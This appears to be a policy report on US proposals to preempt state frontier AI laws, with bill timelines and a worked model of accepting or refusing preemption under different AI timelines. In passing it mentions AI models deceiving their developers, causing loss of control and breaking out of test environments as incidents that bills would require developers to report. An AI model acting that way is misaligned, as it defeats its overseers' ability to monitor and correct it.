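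Money for CAISI could help sooner. Besides the $100 million a year, the draft would let the center charge fees to auditors and large developers and pay technical experts more than the usual government scale allows, according to the section-by-section summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. CSIS reports that the center already has voluntary agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test models before release. More staff could expand that work while the rules for auditors were still out for comment. If timelines are very short, this is probably the most valuable part of the draft, though Congress could also fund CAISI separately.

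### Leicht's three steps

Anton Leicht responds to the weakness of disclosure by treating it as the first of three steps. Developers disclose first, verifiers then check the disclosures, and binding standards come last. This order makes sense because verifiers need written commitments to check, and regulators who have read several rounds of audits are less likely to impose pointless requirements.

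The first two steps only just fit within the draft's three years. By early 2029, CAISI might have three rounds of reports from each large developer, enough to see which safeguards companies keep getting wrong.

The third step is harder to fit in. The Commerce Department could move toward binding standards by defining an acceptable level of risk reduction, but the draft does not clearly provide a consequence for a developer that falls short. Enforceable standards would probably need another act of Congress in 2029, when the first would be about to expire. That deadline might push members to act, since they would otherwise lose the whole system, but they could also let it lapse.

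California's progress suggests that even the first step takes longer than the statute's dates imply. A year after SB 53 passed, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues still listed basic work for the state to do. It had to build a stronger system for evaluating models, make sure that enough information about serious incidents reached the government, and prepare for AI that automates its own research. That pace is tolerable for someone who expects transformative AI in the early 2030s, provided Congress renews the program, but someone who expects it in 2028 would expect it to arrive before policy had finished moving from transparency to verification.

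Leicht's order also has a drawback, because a government that starts with the mildest rule loses time it might have spent on a stronger one. A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that SB 1047, with its required annual audits, would have moved state AI policy forward by about two years. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, believes SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face attack. Both were speaking with hindsight, and Wiener was running for Congress at the time. Still, two years is most of the time the draft's block would last.

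### A list that two very different people signed

The idea that transparency is worth having whatever one expects from AI dates to at least 2024, when Dean Ball and Daniel Kokotajlo proposed four measures in Time magazine. They discussed the measures on The Cognitive Revolution's episode *AGI Lab Transparency Requirements & Whistleblower Protections*.

Kokotajlo had left OpenAI that April after losing hope that it would handle advanced AI responsibly. He risked most of his family's wealth by refusing to sign an exit agreement that would have stopped him from criticizing the company. He thought that developers who trained a human-level AI would not understand it well enough to control it. The accuracy of his 2021 forecast, which covered the years up to 2026, had impressed Ball. In an unfinished and unpublished chapter on 2027, human-level AI arrived and events started to go badly wrong.

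Ball thought some of the excitement and fear about AI was overblown, because institutions absorb new technology more slowly than people expect. He also warned that any rule was very likely to worsen, in some important way, the problem it addressed.

The two agreed that frontier developers should disclose important new capabilities when they observe them in training. They also agreed that developers should publish the document that defines how they want their models to behave, along with their safety cases (structured arguments, with evidence, that a system is safe enough) and risk analyses. Their fourth measure would protect whistleblowers.

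Later laws adopted much but not all of this list. SB 53's frameworks and model reports resemble the published risk analyses, and Ball's 2025 proposal kept the duty to publish model specifications. California protected whistleblowers, though Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. Disclosure of new capabilities as they appear in training has made the least progress, since SB 53 requires a public report only when a developer releases a model. This measure would matter most if a company kept a very powerful system to itself, a possibility Kokotajlo raised in the interview.

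The two forecasters differ greatly, so their support for the same measures is good evidence that the measures are useful whether AI advances quickly or slowly. Their agreement doesn't help anyone decide what to give up for the measures, because neither man proposed a trade. Their interviewer, Nathan Labenz, doubted that companies would consistently follow the rules in good faith and wanted compulsory testing by third parties. The disputes over OpenAI's frameworks support his doubt about disclosure without independent checks.

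### Whether disclosure is worth a concession

Americans for Responsible Innovation made the case against relying on disclosure several months before the June draft. In *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), the group argues that SB 53 sets no minimum standard for a company's promises and gives the state no systematic way to verify compliance and no power to respond to an emergency. The law does not require a developer to reduce a substantial catastrophic risk it discovers in a model already on the market, and a company can abandon a promise by publishing a new policy. Like Bullock, the group worries that Congress would be slow to update a weak federal rule.

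The group gives no date for transformative AI, but its argument is stronger if the date is near. If disclosure works mainly by helping legislators write better laws later, it does little good when transformative AI arrives before they can write them. Someone who expects transformative AI in 2027 could reasonably refuse to give up any state power for a law limited to disclosure. The June draft also includes audits and rulemaking powers, but the audits would come too late for this person.

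Winter and Bullock give the best reply in *Radical Optionality*. They want governments to prepare to regulate by collecting information and building flexible legal powers before they know which rules they will need. They warn that a government that starts preparing only when the risks are unmistakable will probably be too late to respond proportionately. On this view, a disclosure law is worth passing even if it prevents no harm itself, because without it a later legislature would have to guess which rules are needed.

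The events of 2026 give the reply some support. California's officials learned that their reporting threshold was wrong when a real incident fell below it, and within weeks one of the law's former opponents was asking for a stronger version. If the state had waited until 2026 to write its first frontier law, it would have made that mistake during a crisis. But much of the new information came from the victim, the company's own announcement and a prosecutor, so a government can learn a good deal without a transparency law.

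Winter and Bullock's reasoning supports passing a transparency law more clearly than it supports giving up state power to get one. The information such a law produces helps when someone can use it to write a stronger rule. Newsom's office defends SB 53 as a law "designed to be updated", but the block on state laws would suspend California's power to update it.

Congress does not need to displace SB 53 to spare companies from filing the same incident report twice. The law allows California's emergency office to accept compliance with a federal reporting rule that is equivalent or stricter. A developer could then report once, under the federal rule, and California would keep the power to ask for more.

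## How quickly states and Congress acted, and whether waiting improved the offer

California's power to strengthen SB 53 is worth a lot if the state can use it within a year, but very little if that takes five. Supporters and opponents of a federal deal both rely on guesses about how quickly legislatures will act. Supporters think Congress passes technology laws so rarely that advocates shouldn't turn one down. Opponents think states can write better rules within the next few years, and that Congress will offer more the longer advocates hold out. Enough dates are now on record to check both guesses.

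### From a state bill to a state law

The months in parentheses count from the step before.

| Bill | Introduced | Passed | Governor's decision | Takes effect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Feb. 7, 2024 | Aug. 29, 2024 (6.7) | Vetoed Sept. 29, 2024 (1.0) | Never | 7.7 months to the veto |
| California SB 53 | Jan. 7, 2025 | Sept. 13, 2025 (8.2) | Signed Sept. 29, 2025 (0.5) | Jan. 1, 2026 (3.1) | 11.8 months |
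| New York RAISE Act | March 5, 2025 | June 12, 2025 (3.3) | Signed Dec. 19, 2025 (6.2) | Jan. 1, 2027 (12.4) | 21.9 months |
| Illinois SB 315 | Feb. 3, 2026, as SB 3312 | May 29, 2026 (3.8) | Signed July 6, 2026 (1.2) | Jan. 1, 2027 (5.9) | 10.9 months |

Newsom signed SB 53 exactly one year after he vetoed SB 1047. California took almost 23 months from the introduction of SB 1047 to bring a frontier AI law into force, and that law was much weaker than SB 1047.

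Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology legislation, dates Illinois's SB 315 to January 2025, but the bill was then a technical amendment to a law on predatory lending. The Senate replaced its entire text in May 2026 and passed it on May 21, and the House passed it eight days later. The AI text began as a separate bill, SB 3312, which Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed on February 3, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *AI Safety Measures Act* (2026) record. The official synopsis of that first version lists safety frameworks, incident reports and fines but no audit, so lawmakers apparently added the country's only mandatory audit of frontier developers less than four months after the filing.

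SB 53 started as a bill on whistleblowers and public computing. Senator Wiener added the transparency duties in July 2025, about two months before the bill passed.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in a little over three months, but Governor Kathy Hochul took six more to sign it, after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. Developers then got another year to prepare. Illinois gave them less time for most duties but more for the hardest, the audits, which begin on January 1, 2028, according to DLA Piper (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives the same date for large developers' safety frameworks, nearly 23 months after Edly-Allen filed her bill. From January 2027, developers must have a current disclosure statement on file to operate a frontier model in Illinois.

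A state that builds on an earlier state's text can enact a frontier AI law in five to ten months, and the law takes effect three to twelve months later. Few legislatures can start at any time of year. New York and Illinois do most of their lawmaking between January and early summer, so neither could easily have passed a law in response to the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face before 2027. A bill filed in January 2027 would take effect around the end of that year at Illinois's pace and in late 2028 at New York's.

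These three states are the only ones with a frontier law, and California's first attempt ended in a veto. *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), an Associated Press article published by ABC News, reports that state lawmakers had stepped back from broader AI bills that governors found too onerous. But a single large state can change what every frontier developer does, so opponents of preemption do not need many states to pass laws. They also have some reason to expect the next law to pass faster, since the Illinois bill passed almost unanimously, with Republican votes.

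### Nineteen months in Congress

All three governors signed their laws after May 2025, when the House put the ten-year moratorium into its budget bill. Over the same nineteen months, Congress did not enact a law preempting state AI laws or imposing any duty on frontier developers.

| Date | Federal effort | What came of it |
|---|---|---|
| May 22, 2025 | House passes the moratorium in the budget bill | The Senate struck it on July 1 |
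| Late 2025 | Preemption in the annual defense bill | Congress left it out |
| Dec. 11, 2025 | President Trump's executive order against state AI laws | No sign by mid-June 2026 of a lawsuit against a state or of withheld money |
| March 2026 | White House framework | Recommendations only |
| June 4, 2026 | Great American AI Act | A discussion draft, which the sponsors rewrote |
| July 23, 2026 | FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 | Referred to two House committees; Trahan revised it in November |
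| September 2026 | Senate negotiators' draft | No published text when Reuters reported the terms |
| Nov. 19, 2026 | Outline of the SAFE AI Act | A discussion draft of the bill followed in early December |
| Early December 2026 | Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act | Newly introduced |

The executive order was an attempt to do some of this without Congress. It told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state laws that were more than "minimally burdensome", and it threatened states' broadband grants. It doesn't seem to have deterred states. The Associated Press quotes Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum as saying state lawmakers introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025.

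Congress sometimes acts quickly. The House passed the moratorium within weeks of the first committee text. The Take It Down Act, which bans the publication of intimate images without consent, including AI fakes, had almost no opponents and became law in May 2025, four months after its sponsors reintroduced it. Disagreement over what frontier AI legislation should contain, above all over state laws, has held it up, and a sense of urgency does not settle that disagreement.

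### What changed between June and July

The FRONTIER Act was introduced seven weeks after the June draft, backed by three Republicans and three Democrats, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), a release from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office. Its biggest change was to which state laws it would block. The June draft would have stopped states from "specifically regulating the development" of models. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would instead block state laws on what developers disclose, who audits them, and which incidents they report, in each case only for catastrophic risk. It expressly preserves states' general laws, rules on how people use AI, laws protecting minors, and control of their own purchases. The summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the state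 laws it targets.

This is close to the amendment that Bullock thought would satisfy most of the draft's safety critics. It won over Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group that had objected to the June version. Rep. Lori Trahan's office attributed that support to rewriting the bill around the group's central concern.

The trade is less clearly better for someone mainly worried about the next frontier law, because the block in the July text has no expiry date. A state could immediately go back to writing rules on children and chatbots, but it could not require a better audit or a fuller incident report in 2028 or 2031. However, the three blocked subjects do not obviously cover a state law that forbids a company to release an unreasonably dangerous model, as long as the law does not depend on certification or outside review. A court would have to decide whether the July text blocks such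 a law, but the June draft almost certainly would have.

On the federal side, the bill was stronger in most respects:

- The commerce secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals, and violations could cost $10 million a day.
- Developers would report critical safety incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days, as *Congress moves at tech pace* points out.
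- Reportable incidents would include loss of control, with no requirement that anyone be hurt, and a model deceiving its developer, which the June draft had left out.
- Auditors would judge the largest developers against a standard, that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

No other federal official, including the president, could restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk except through this emergency procedure. Had these rules been in force, the administration might have had to handle the withdrawal of Fable 5 with written findings and a hearing, which Bullock thought had been missing.

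Other parts of the bill would worry someone who expects fast progress. The Commerce Department could raise the computing threshold that brings a model under the law but could not lower it, even if better algorithms let developers train dangerous models with less computing power. The bill also dropped the whistleblower protections. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that the bill gives employees no way to report violations, and it still opposes the block on state safeguards.

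The duties would also start no sooner. Regulators would have 180 days to write their rules, and developers a year to publish frameworks and hire auditors. If the president had signed the bill on January 1, 2027, the first federal audits would have been due the day the Illinois audits begin.

When the Senate took up the subject in September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) record showed no action on the bill after its July 23 referral.

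### The Senate's draft and the groups' reply

On September 11, Reuters described the Senate's terms, citing two Senate aides, a lobbyist and another person close to the talks (Stan 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Developers of the most capable models would owe a duty of care, requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge that decision in federal court. The bill would override state AI laws.

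Three senators ran the talks: John Thune, the Republican majority leader; Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee; and Amy Klobuchar, the senior Democrat involved. They had not settled how much power the government would have or who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to verify and test their models.

This was a large concession compared with earlier offers. Six months before, the White House framework had proposed no duty on severe risks. Now the Republican leader of the Senate was discussing a power to keep models off the market. In June 2025, Amodei had asked only for a national transparency standard.

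Safety groups asked for more. On September 16, the Alliance for Secure AI, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode AI, the Future of Life Institute and others sent Senate leaders a letter, posted by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). They wanted binding standards written by the government, mandatory independent audits, and a federal floor that states could build on. They called these the minimum they would expect from a federal framework and warned against giving up strong state laws for weaker federal standards. In effect, they had stopped negotiating over how long or how broad a block on state laws should be.

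Critics thought Anthropic was moving the other way. In October Politico published a draft bill the company had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder than it is today. Many safety advocates also criticized it. In its June framework, the company had asked Congress for testing and eventually a power to block releases before any preemption, so the draft seems to have departed from its public terms.

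### November

On November 19, two weeks after the midterm elections, two proposals appeared that would leave states free to go further than federal law. Trahan revised the FRONTIER Act so that it would no longer displace stronger state laws. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. Jacobs calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's press release, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Maloy wanted room for Utah to set its own safeguards, so the demand does not come only from Democrats.

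By early December, the SAFE AI Act was a full discussion draft and Schiff had introduced the MONITOR Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three bills, all of which would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department with some power to block dangerous models. None would preempt stronger state laws.

| | Revised FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
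|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests or audits models | Independent verification organizations | Independent verification organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main control on release | Government power to block dangerous models, no binding federal standards | A license before release | Government safety standards and a power to block release |
| Republican support | Obernolte not formally on the revised bill | None | Maloy |

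The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three written with very fast progress in mind. It would let CAISI require companies to keep the growth of their models' capabilities within stated bounds and to maintain a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues read this as letting CAISI ban fully automated AI research, which the shortest timelines usually depend on. The bill would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties.

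The same writers say the proposal's main weakness is that most of it would not take effect until 18 months after enactment. The secretary's power to halt a model in an emergency would begin almost immediately.

### Who can deliver a law

*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) reports that the November elections gave Democrats control of both chambers of Congress from January 2027. Democrats will pick the committee chairs and decide which bills reach the floor. They also lead all three of the new proposals, so a House vote on one of them is likely enough to plan for.

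A bill that has not passed dies when the new Congress convenes on January 3, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce theirs. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to get past a filibuster, and a Democratic majority won't have them without Republicans. The president can also veto the bill, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, expects that any AI law will have to survive a veto from an administration that wants light regulation. He sees that as a chance for a modest bill.

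It is unclear whether Trump would veto a frontier bill. His executive order of June 2, 2026 rejected compulsory licensing and, according to Akin Gump's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* (2026), cut the government's early access to new models from 90 days in earlier drafts to 30. But ten days later his officials forced Fable 5 off the market, and Hashim and colleagues describe the MONITOR Act's licensing system as a formal version of what the administration already does. A president who controls releases informally might welcome a statute, or he might see no reason to accept one that subjects his decisions to hearings and judges.

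The veto matters to the preemption debate because it changes which proposals count as real offers. Under the revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, the industry and the White House would concede a great deal and get nothing on state laws, so these bills are closer to the safety groups' own position than to a bargain. The last proposal from people who could deliver Republican votes was the Senate draft, which overrode state laws. Proposals from the groups' allies improved enormously, while those backed by Republican leaders improved a good deal but still blocked state laws.

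### Two predictions from 2025

Leicht expected in 2025 that the openings for frontier policy would shrink after the midterms, as voters' other worries about AI crowded out catastrophic risk. A month after the midterms, that looks wrong. Congress had more serious frontier bills before it than ever. Leicht had also argued that groups like Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media, the Institute for Family Studies and Public Citizen had little reason to fight for a rule on frontier models, but all four signed the letter of September 16, which was almost entirely about frontier risks. Signing a letter is a much smaller commitment than a vote or a campaign. In December, Transformer, the newsletter Hashim and his colleagues write for, published a poll that found voters want the next president to back an AI slowdown.

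One event did fit the crowding out that Leicht described. Before the August recess, Cruz canceled a committee session on AI legislation, saying he wanted to concentrate on child safety, which delayed the Senate by at least a month.

His revised forecast, that a frontier law could pass between early and late 2027, seems more plausible, though nobody can test it yet. If it is right, that period will last about ten months and has not started.

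The opponents of preemption expected better terms with time, and on paper they got them. The offers went from a ten-year ban with nothing in return, to a three-year block with audits, to a narrower block with emergency powers, and then to bills with no block on stronger state laws. The opponents plainly caused some of this change. Public Knowledge and others objected in June, and the sponsors narrowed the bill within seven weeks. Leicht feared that the campaign against Trahan would scare off politicians who might accept a hard trade. That has not happened with Trahan herself, who came back with a bill her critics liked better. Obernolte is the better test of Leicht's fear, and he had not joined her by early December, though Trahan says the two are still talking.

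The rest of the improvement came more from events than from waiting. Jacobs justified her bill by pointing to models that "break out of test environments", and Beyer cited "recent AI incidents". The groups' letter also opens with the summer's incidents. Those who favored waiting were right that the politics would shift, but the shift happened because the systems became more dangerous sooner than most people had expected. That is limited comfort for someone with short timelines, because the terms improved only after some of the time in which they could have helped had passed.

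### What an unenacted bill costs

No federal statute yet requires a frontier developer to publish a safety framework, report an incident or let in an auditor. How much the delay mattered depends on whether a law could have passed earlier. If Congress had rushed the June draft through and the president had signed it on October 1, 2026, frameworks and audits would have been due by October 2027. If he signs the SAFE AI Act on July 1, 2027, which would be fast, most of its duties will begin in January 2029, fifteen months after those in the June draft would have. An advocate who expects transformative AI in the middle of 2028 would have expected about nine months of federal frameworks and audits before it under the June draft, but almost no federal duties under the SAFE AI Act apart from the emergency power.

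Refusing the June draft could have caused a delay of at most fifteen months, and probably caused less, since Leicht himself thought the draft would very likely never pass. Refusal also preserved the state rules that the draft would have suspended when signed. SB 53 stayed in force, and the New York and Illinois laws take effect on January 1, 2027.

The emergency power further complicates the comparison, because the June draft had no such power, while in the July bill and the SAFE AI Act it would start at or soon after enactment. Someone worried about one very dangerous model in 2028 would benefit more from a law signed in mid-2027 with a working power to stop that model than from a disclosure law signed in 2026. But Trump's term runs until January 2029, so a frontier law that he will not sign, and that Congress cannot pass over his veto, has to wait for his successor. If that law followed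 the SAFE AI Act's schedule, its main duties would begin in the second half of 2030 at the earliest. Someone with a 2028 timeline therefore has to consider what Trump will accept, and he is known to favor preemption.

Meanwhile the companies and the White House have gone ahead without a statute. On December 3 the administration's AI task force and company leaders set deadlines for an accord on frontier safety. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX are to hire outside safety auditors by December 31, a full year before Illinois can require an audit. Control standards and board reviews are to follow in January. But the accord is "nonbinding", according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), and a company that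 dislikes what its auditor finds can end the arrangement. The September letter had already pointed out that earlier promises of this kind reach only as far as the companies allow.

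## A worked comparison of accepting and refusing under different timelines

Two advocates who both expect transformative AI within a few years can reach opposite conclusions about a preemption bargain without either making a mistake. The example below shows how, using a model and numbers invented for this report.

### The model

Suppose Congress can pass a bargain today and transformative AI will arrive in T years. The model adds up only the protection that laws give against severe risks before then. If advocates accept the bargain, the state frontier laws lose force immediately, and federal duties start after a delay. If advocates refuse, the current state laws stay in force, and the states add a stronger rule after a longer delay.

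- Accepting yields f × max(0, T − a).
- Refusing yields s × T + h × max(0, T − d).

The expression max(0, …) turns a negative number into zero, so a rule that would start after transformative AI arrives counts for nothing.

| Variable | Meaning | Value | The disagreement it stands for |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | Years until transformative AI | 0.5 to 4 | How fast AI will progress |
| f | Yearly protection from the federal duties | 2 | Whether federal disclosure, audits and expertise would make models much safer |
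| s | Yearly protection from current state laws | 1 | How much the country would lose on the day the block began |
| h | Expected yearly protection from a stronger state rule, added to s | 2 | Whether states would really go further, and how much it would help |
| a | Years before the federal duties apply | 0.5 | How quickly Washington can put a new law to work |
| d | Years before a stronger state rule is in place | 2 | How quickly states can act |

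One point is one year of protection from today's state frontier laws, so s equals 1 by definition. Setting f at 2 is a guess that the federal duties would protect people twice as well each year. Because h is an expected value, a 50% chance of a state rule worth 4 points a year counts as 2.

The half-year delay is a rough average. Under the U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act, reports on new models would start at signing and safety frameworks up to a year later. If half of the law's value began at signing and the other half a year later, the total would be the same as if all of it began after half a year, as long as transformative AI was at least a year away.

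### What the numbers give

| Years until transformative AI | Accepting | Refusing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | Refuse |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Tie |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | Accept |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | Tie |
| 4 | 7 | 8 | Refuse |

In the three-year row, accepting and refusing both score 5 points. Accepting would give two and a half years of the federal duties, at 2 points a year. Refusing would give three years of the current state laws, worth 3 points, and one year of the stronger state rule, worth 2.

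With these numbers, accepting is better only if transformative AI arrives between one and three years from now. If it comes sooner, the federal duties don't have time to make up for the half year without state laws. If it comes later, the stronger state rule would have had time to outweigh them. Accepting does best at two years, just before that rule would start. Someone who expects transformative AI in two years should therefore accept, while someone who expects it in six months or four years should refuse, even though all three have short timelines.

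Few people are sure of a single date. For someone who gives equal chances to one, two, three and four years, accepting and refusing both average 4 points. The totals differ only at two years, where accepting leads by a point, and at four, where refusing leads by a point. The choice therefore depends on which of those two dates looks more likely.

Even a small chance of a long wait for transformative AI can make refusing the better choice. After the third year, refusing gains a point a year on accepting, and at ten years it leads by 26 to 19. Someone who thought the two ends of Bullock's range, two years and ten, were equally likely would average 14 points from refusing and 11 from accepting. This result assumes a permanent block on state laws, as in the July text.

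### Changing one assumption at a time

Each cell below gives the score for accepting, then the score for refusing.

| Change | T = 1 | T = 2 | T = 3 | T = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 1 | 3 to 2 | 5 to 5 | 7 to 8 |
| States have a stronger rule after one year (d = 1) | 1 to 1 | 3 to 4 | 5 to 7 | 7 to 10 |
| State laws stay in force until the federal duties begin | 1.5 to 1 | 3.5 to 2 | 5.5 to 5 | 7.5 to 8 |
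| The block ends at year 3 and a stronger state rule follows at once | 1 to 1 | 3 to 2 | 5 to 5 | 9 to 8 |
| Federal duties start after one year (a = 1) | 0 to 1 | 2 to 2 | 4 to 5 | 6 to 8 |

If states need only one year, accepting does no better than refusing at any date. States would need about one year at Illinois's pace and about two at New York's, so both delays are realistic, though a tougher bill might take longer to win the votes.

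A slower federal start has nearly the same effect. With a one-year delay, accepting can at best tie with refusing, and only if transformative AI arrives in exactly two years. When f is twice s and h is at least as large as s, accepting can beat refusing only if the states would take more than twice as long to start as the federal government. An advocate could reasonably spend more effort on a bill's start dates than on the exact wording of its duties.

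Keeping the state laws in force until the federal duties begin adds half a point to accepting at every date in the table, so refusing overtakes accepting at three and a half years instead of three. This would add little burden for developers, since they already comply with SB 53. But the June 2026 draft would have suspended the state laws as soon as the president signed it.

The July text is less clear on this point because it would bar states from enforcing any law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on developers in the blocked areas, but doesn't define "new". If a court took the word to mean obligations that states create after the bill becomes law, SB 53 would survive and could cover the gap. The *Section-by-Section Summary, FRONTIER Act* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan suggests otherwise, because it names SB 53 among the laws the clause targets.

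The sunset variation appears to favor accepting, which wins by 9 to 8 at four years. Accepting gets 7 points from federal duties that have continued past the third year and 2 from a stronger state rule. The older state laws would also return, but they add no points because they would largely repeat the federal duties.

That result depends on two generous assumptions. One is that the federal duties outlast the block on state laws. They would under Dean Ball's design, but in the June draft nearly all of them would expire on the same day as the block. If they expire together, accepting gives 5 points over the first three years and 3 in the fourth, when the older state laws count again. Accepting and refusing then both total 8 points at four years and stay equal at every later date.

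The states also have to be ready with a stronger rule on the day the block ends, but the June draft would forbid them to "establish" one before then. If they needed another year, and the federal duties had expired, accepting would score 6 at four years and refusing would score 8, and accepting would stay 2 points behind permanently. A clause letting states pass laws during the block that take effect afterward would prevent that loss.

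### What each side would put into the formula

Leicht's case for a deal amounts to a high f, a low h and a long d. He did not think a federal copy of SB 53 would win over safety advocates. If f equals 1, they would also lose at every date, because they would give up the state laws today for equivalent duties that start later. For f to be well above s, the federal law has to do something the states cannot.

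How far the June draft does that is debatable. Its requirements for safety frameworks and incident reports closely match those in the state laws, so most of the extra value would have to come from licensed auditors, federal rulemaking and money for CAISI. Its fines might even be milder, because it would limit a continuing violation to $1 million a day, whereas the Future of Privacy Forum thinks the state laws might let a prosecutor charge several violations in one day. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the auditors would also be immune from claims for losses caused by a model they had audited. An auditor that approved everything would therefore mainly risk its license.

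A high f is more plausible for the July bill, because an auditor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours, and the secretary could then stop the model. But this part of the law would also take the longest to start. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write the rules for these auditors, and the largest developers would have a year from the first license to hire one. A developer could therefore wait about a year and a half after signing, or longer if licensing ran late. The power to block releases that Stan reported from the Senate talks would raise f further.

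Most of the broad coalition against preemption would set s higher from the start. The model includes only protection against severe risks, but unions and children's charities also value the laws on workers, chatbots and privacy that they feared the June draft would displace. If those losses raised s to 2, refusing would be the better choice at every date. The narrower preemption in the July text would lower s again for these groups.

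The hardest number to agree on is h. CSIS reviewed state legislation through June 2026 and found that the most ambitious proposals had made little progress, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice had become law. Anyone who expects that pattern to continue should set h at about 1. At h = 1, accepting would score higher at every date beyond one year and lead by exactly one point from the second year on.

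Bullock expects the pattern to break, so his h is high. His f is also well above s, because he trusts the Commerce Department more than any state to run audits. Someone can hold both views and still refuse the June draft, since it would block all the stronger state laws. Bullock called a narrower block a very reasonable compromise. It would let states pass some of those laws alongside the federal duties, so accepting it would not mean giving up all of h.

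Only one of the six variables, T, comes directly from a forecast of AI progress. The other five are judgments about governments, which helps explain why people with similar timelines, such as those at OpenAI and Anthropic, could treat preemption so differently.

### What the arithmetic leaves out

Transformative AI will probably arrive gradually. Mythos could find and exploit software vulnerabilities long before any model could run a laboratory without people, and protection against hacking was already useful in the spring of 2026. Some protection also stays useful after AI becomes transformative, since laws can still limit slower harms such as mass surveillance. Counting those later years has the same effect as a longer T, which favors refusing if the block is permanent.

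The model also weights every year equally. Bullock expects risks to grow with capabilities, so the last year before transformative AI should count for more than the first. In the extreme case where only the final twelve months count, accepting wins by 2 to 1 if transformative AI is two years away, and refusing wins by 3 to 2 if it is three or four years away. The break-even point falls from three years to two and a half. Someone with that view would care mainly about which laws will be in force at the end, and would value a head start on weaker ones less.

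The protection values are all guesses, and some could be far off. If the Commerce Department ignored the auditors' reports, f might be close to zero, and h might be too if a court struck down a state's stronger rule. Very different values of s are also plausible, given the disputes over SB 53's first eleven months. Only the ratios between the three affect the choice, so advocates can argue about whether a federal audit is worth twice as much as a state report without agreeing on what either is worth in lives or dollars.

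Refusing may also lead to a better federal law, as the bills of November and December 2026 suggest. If it brings a one-in-three chance of a federal floor that is worth 3 points a year, takes effect after two years and leaves states free to regulate, refusing gains an expected point a year from then on. It then overtakes accepting after two and a half years, again earlier than it otherwise would. The two-year delay matches the SAFE AI Act if the president signs it in mid-2027. A smaller chance or a slower Congress would bring the date forward by less.

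The model also omits the possibility that accepting improves federal policy. The July bill would have the Commerce Department review its minimum requirements for safety frameworks at least once a year, so f could rise as officials learned from the reports. An advocate who counts the chance that refusing leads to a better federal law should also count the improvement of a law already accepted.
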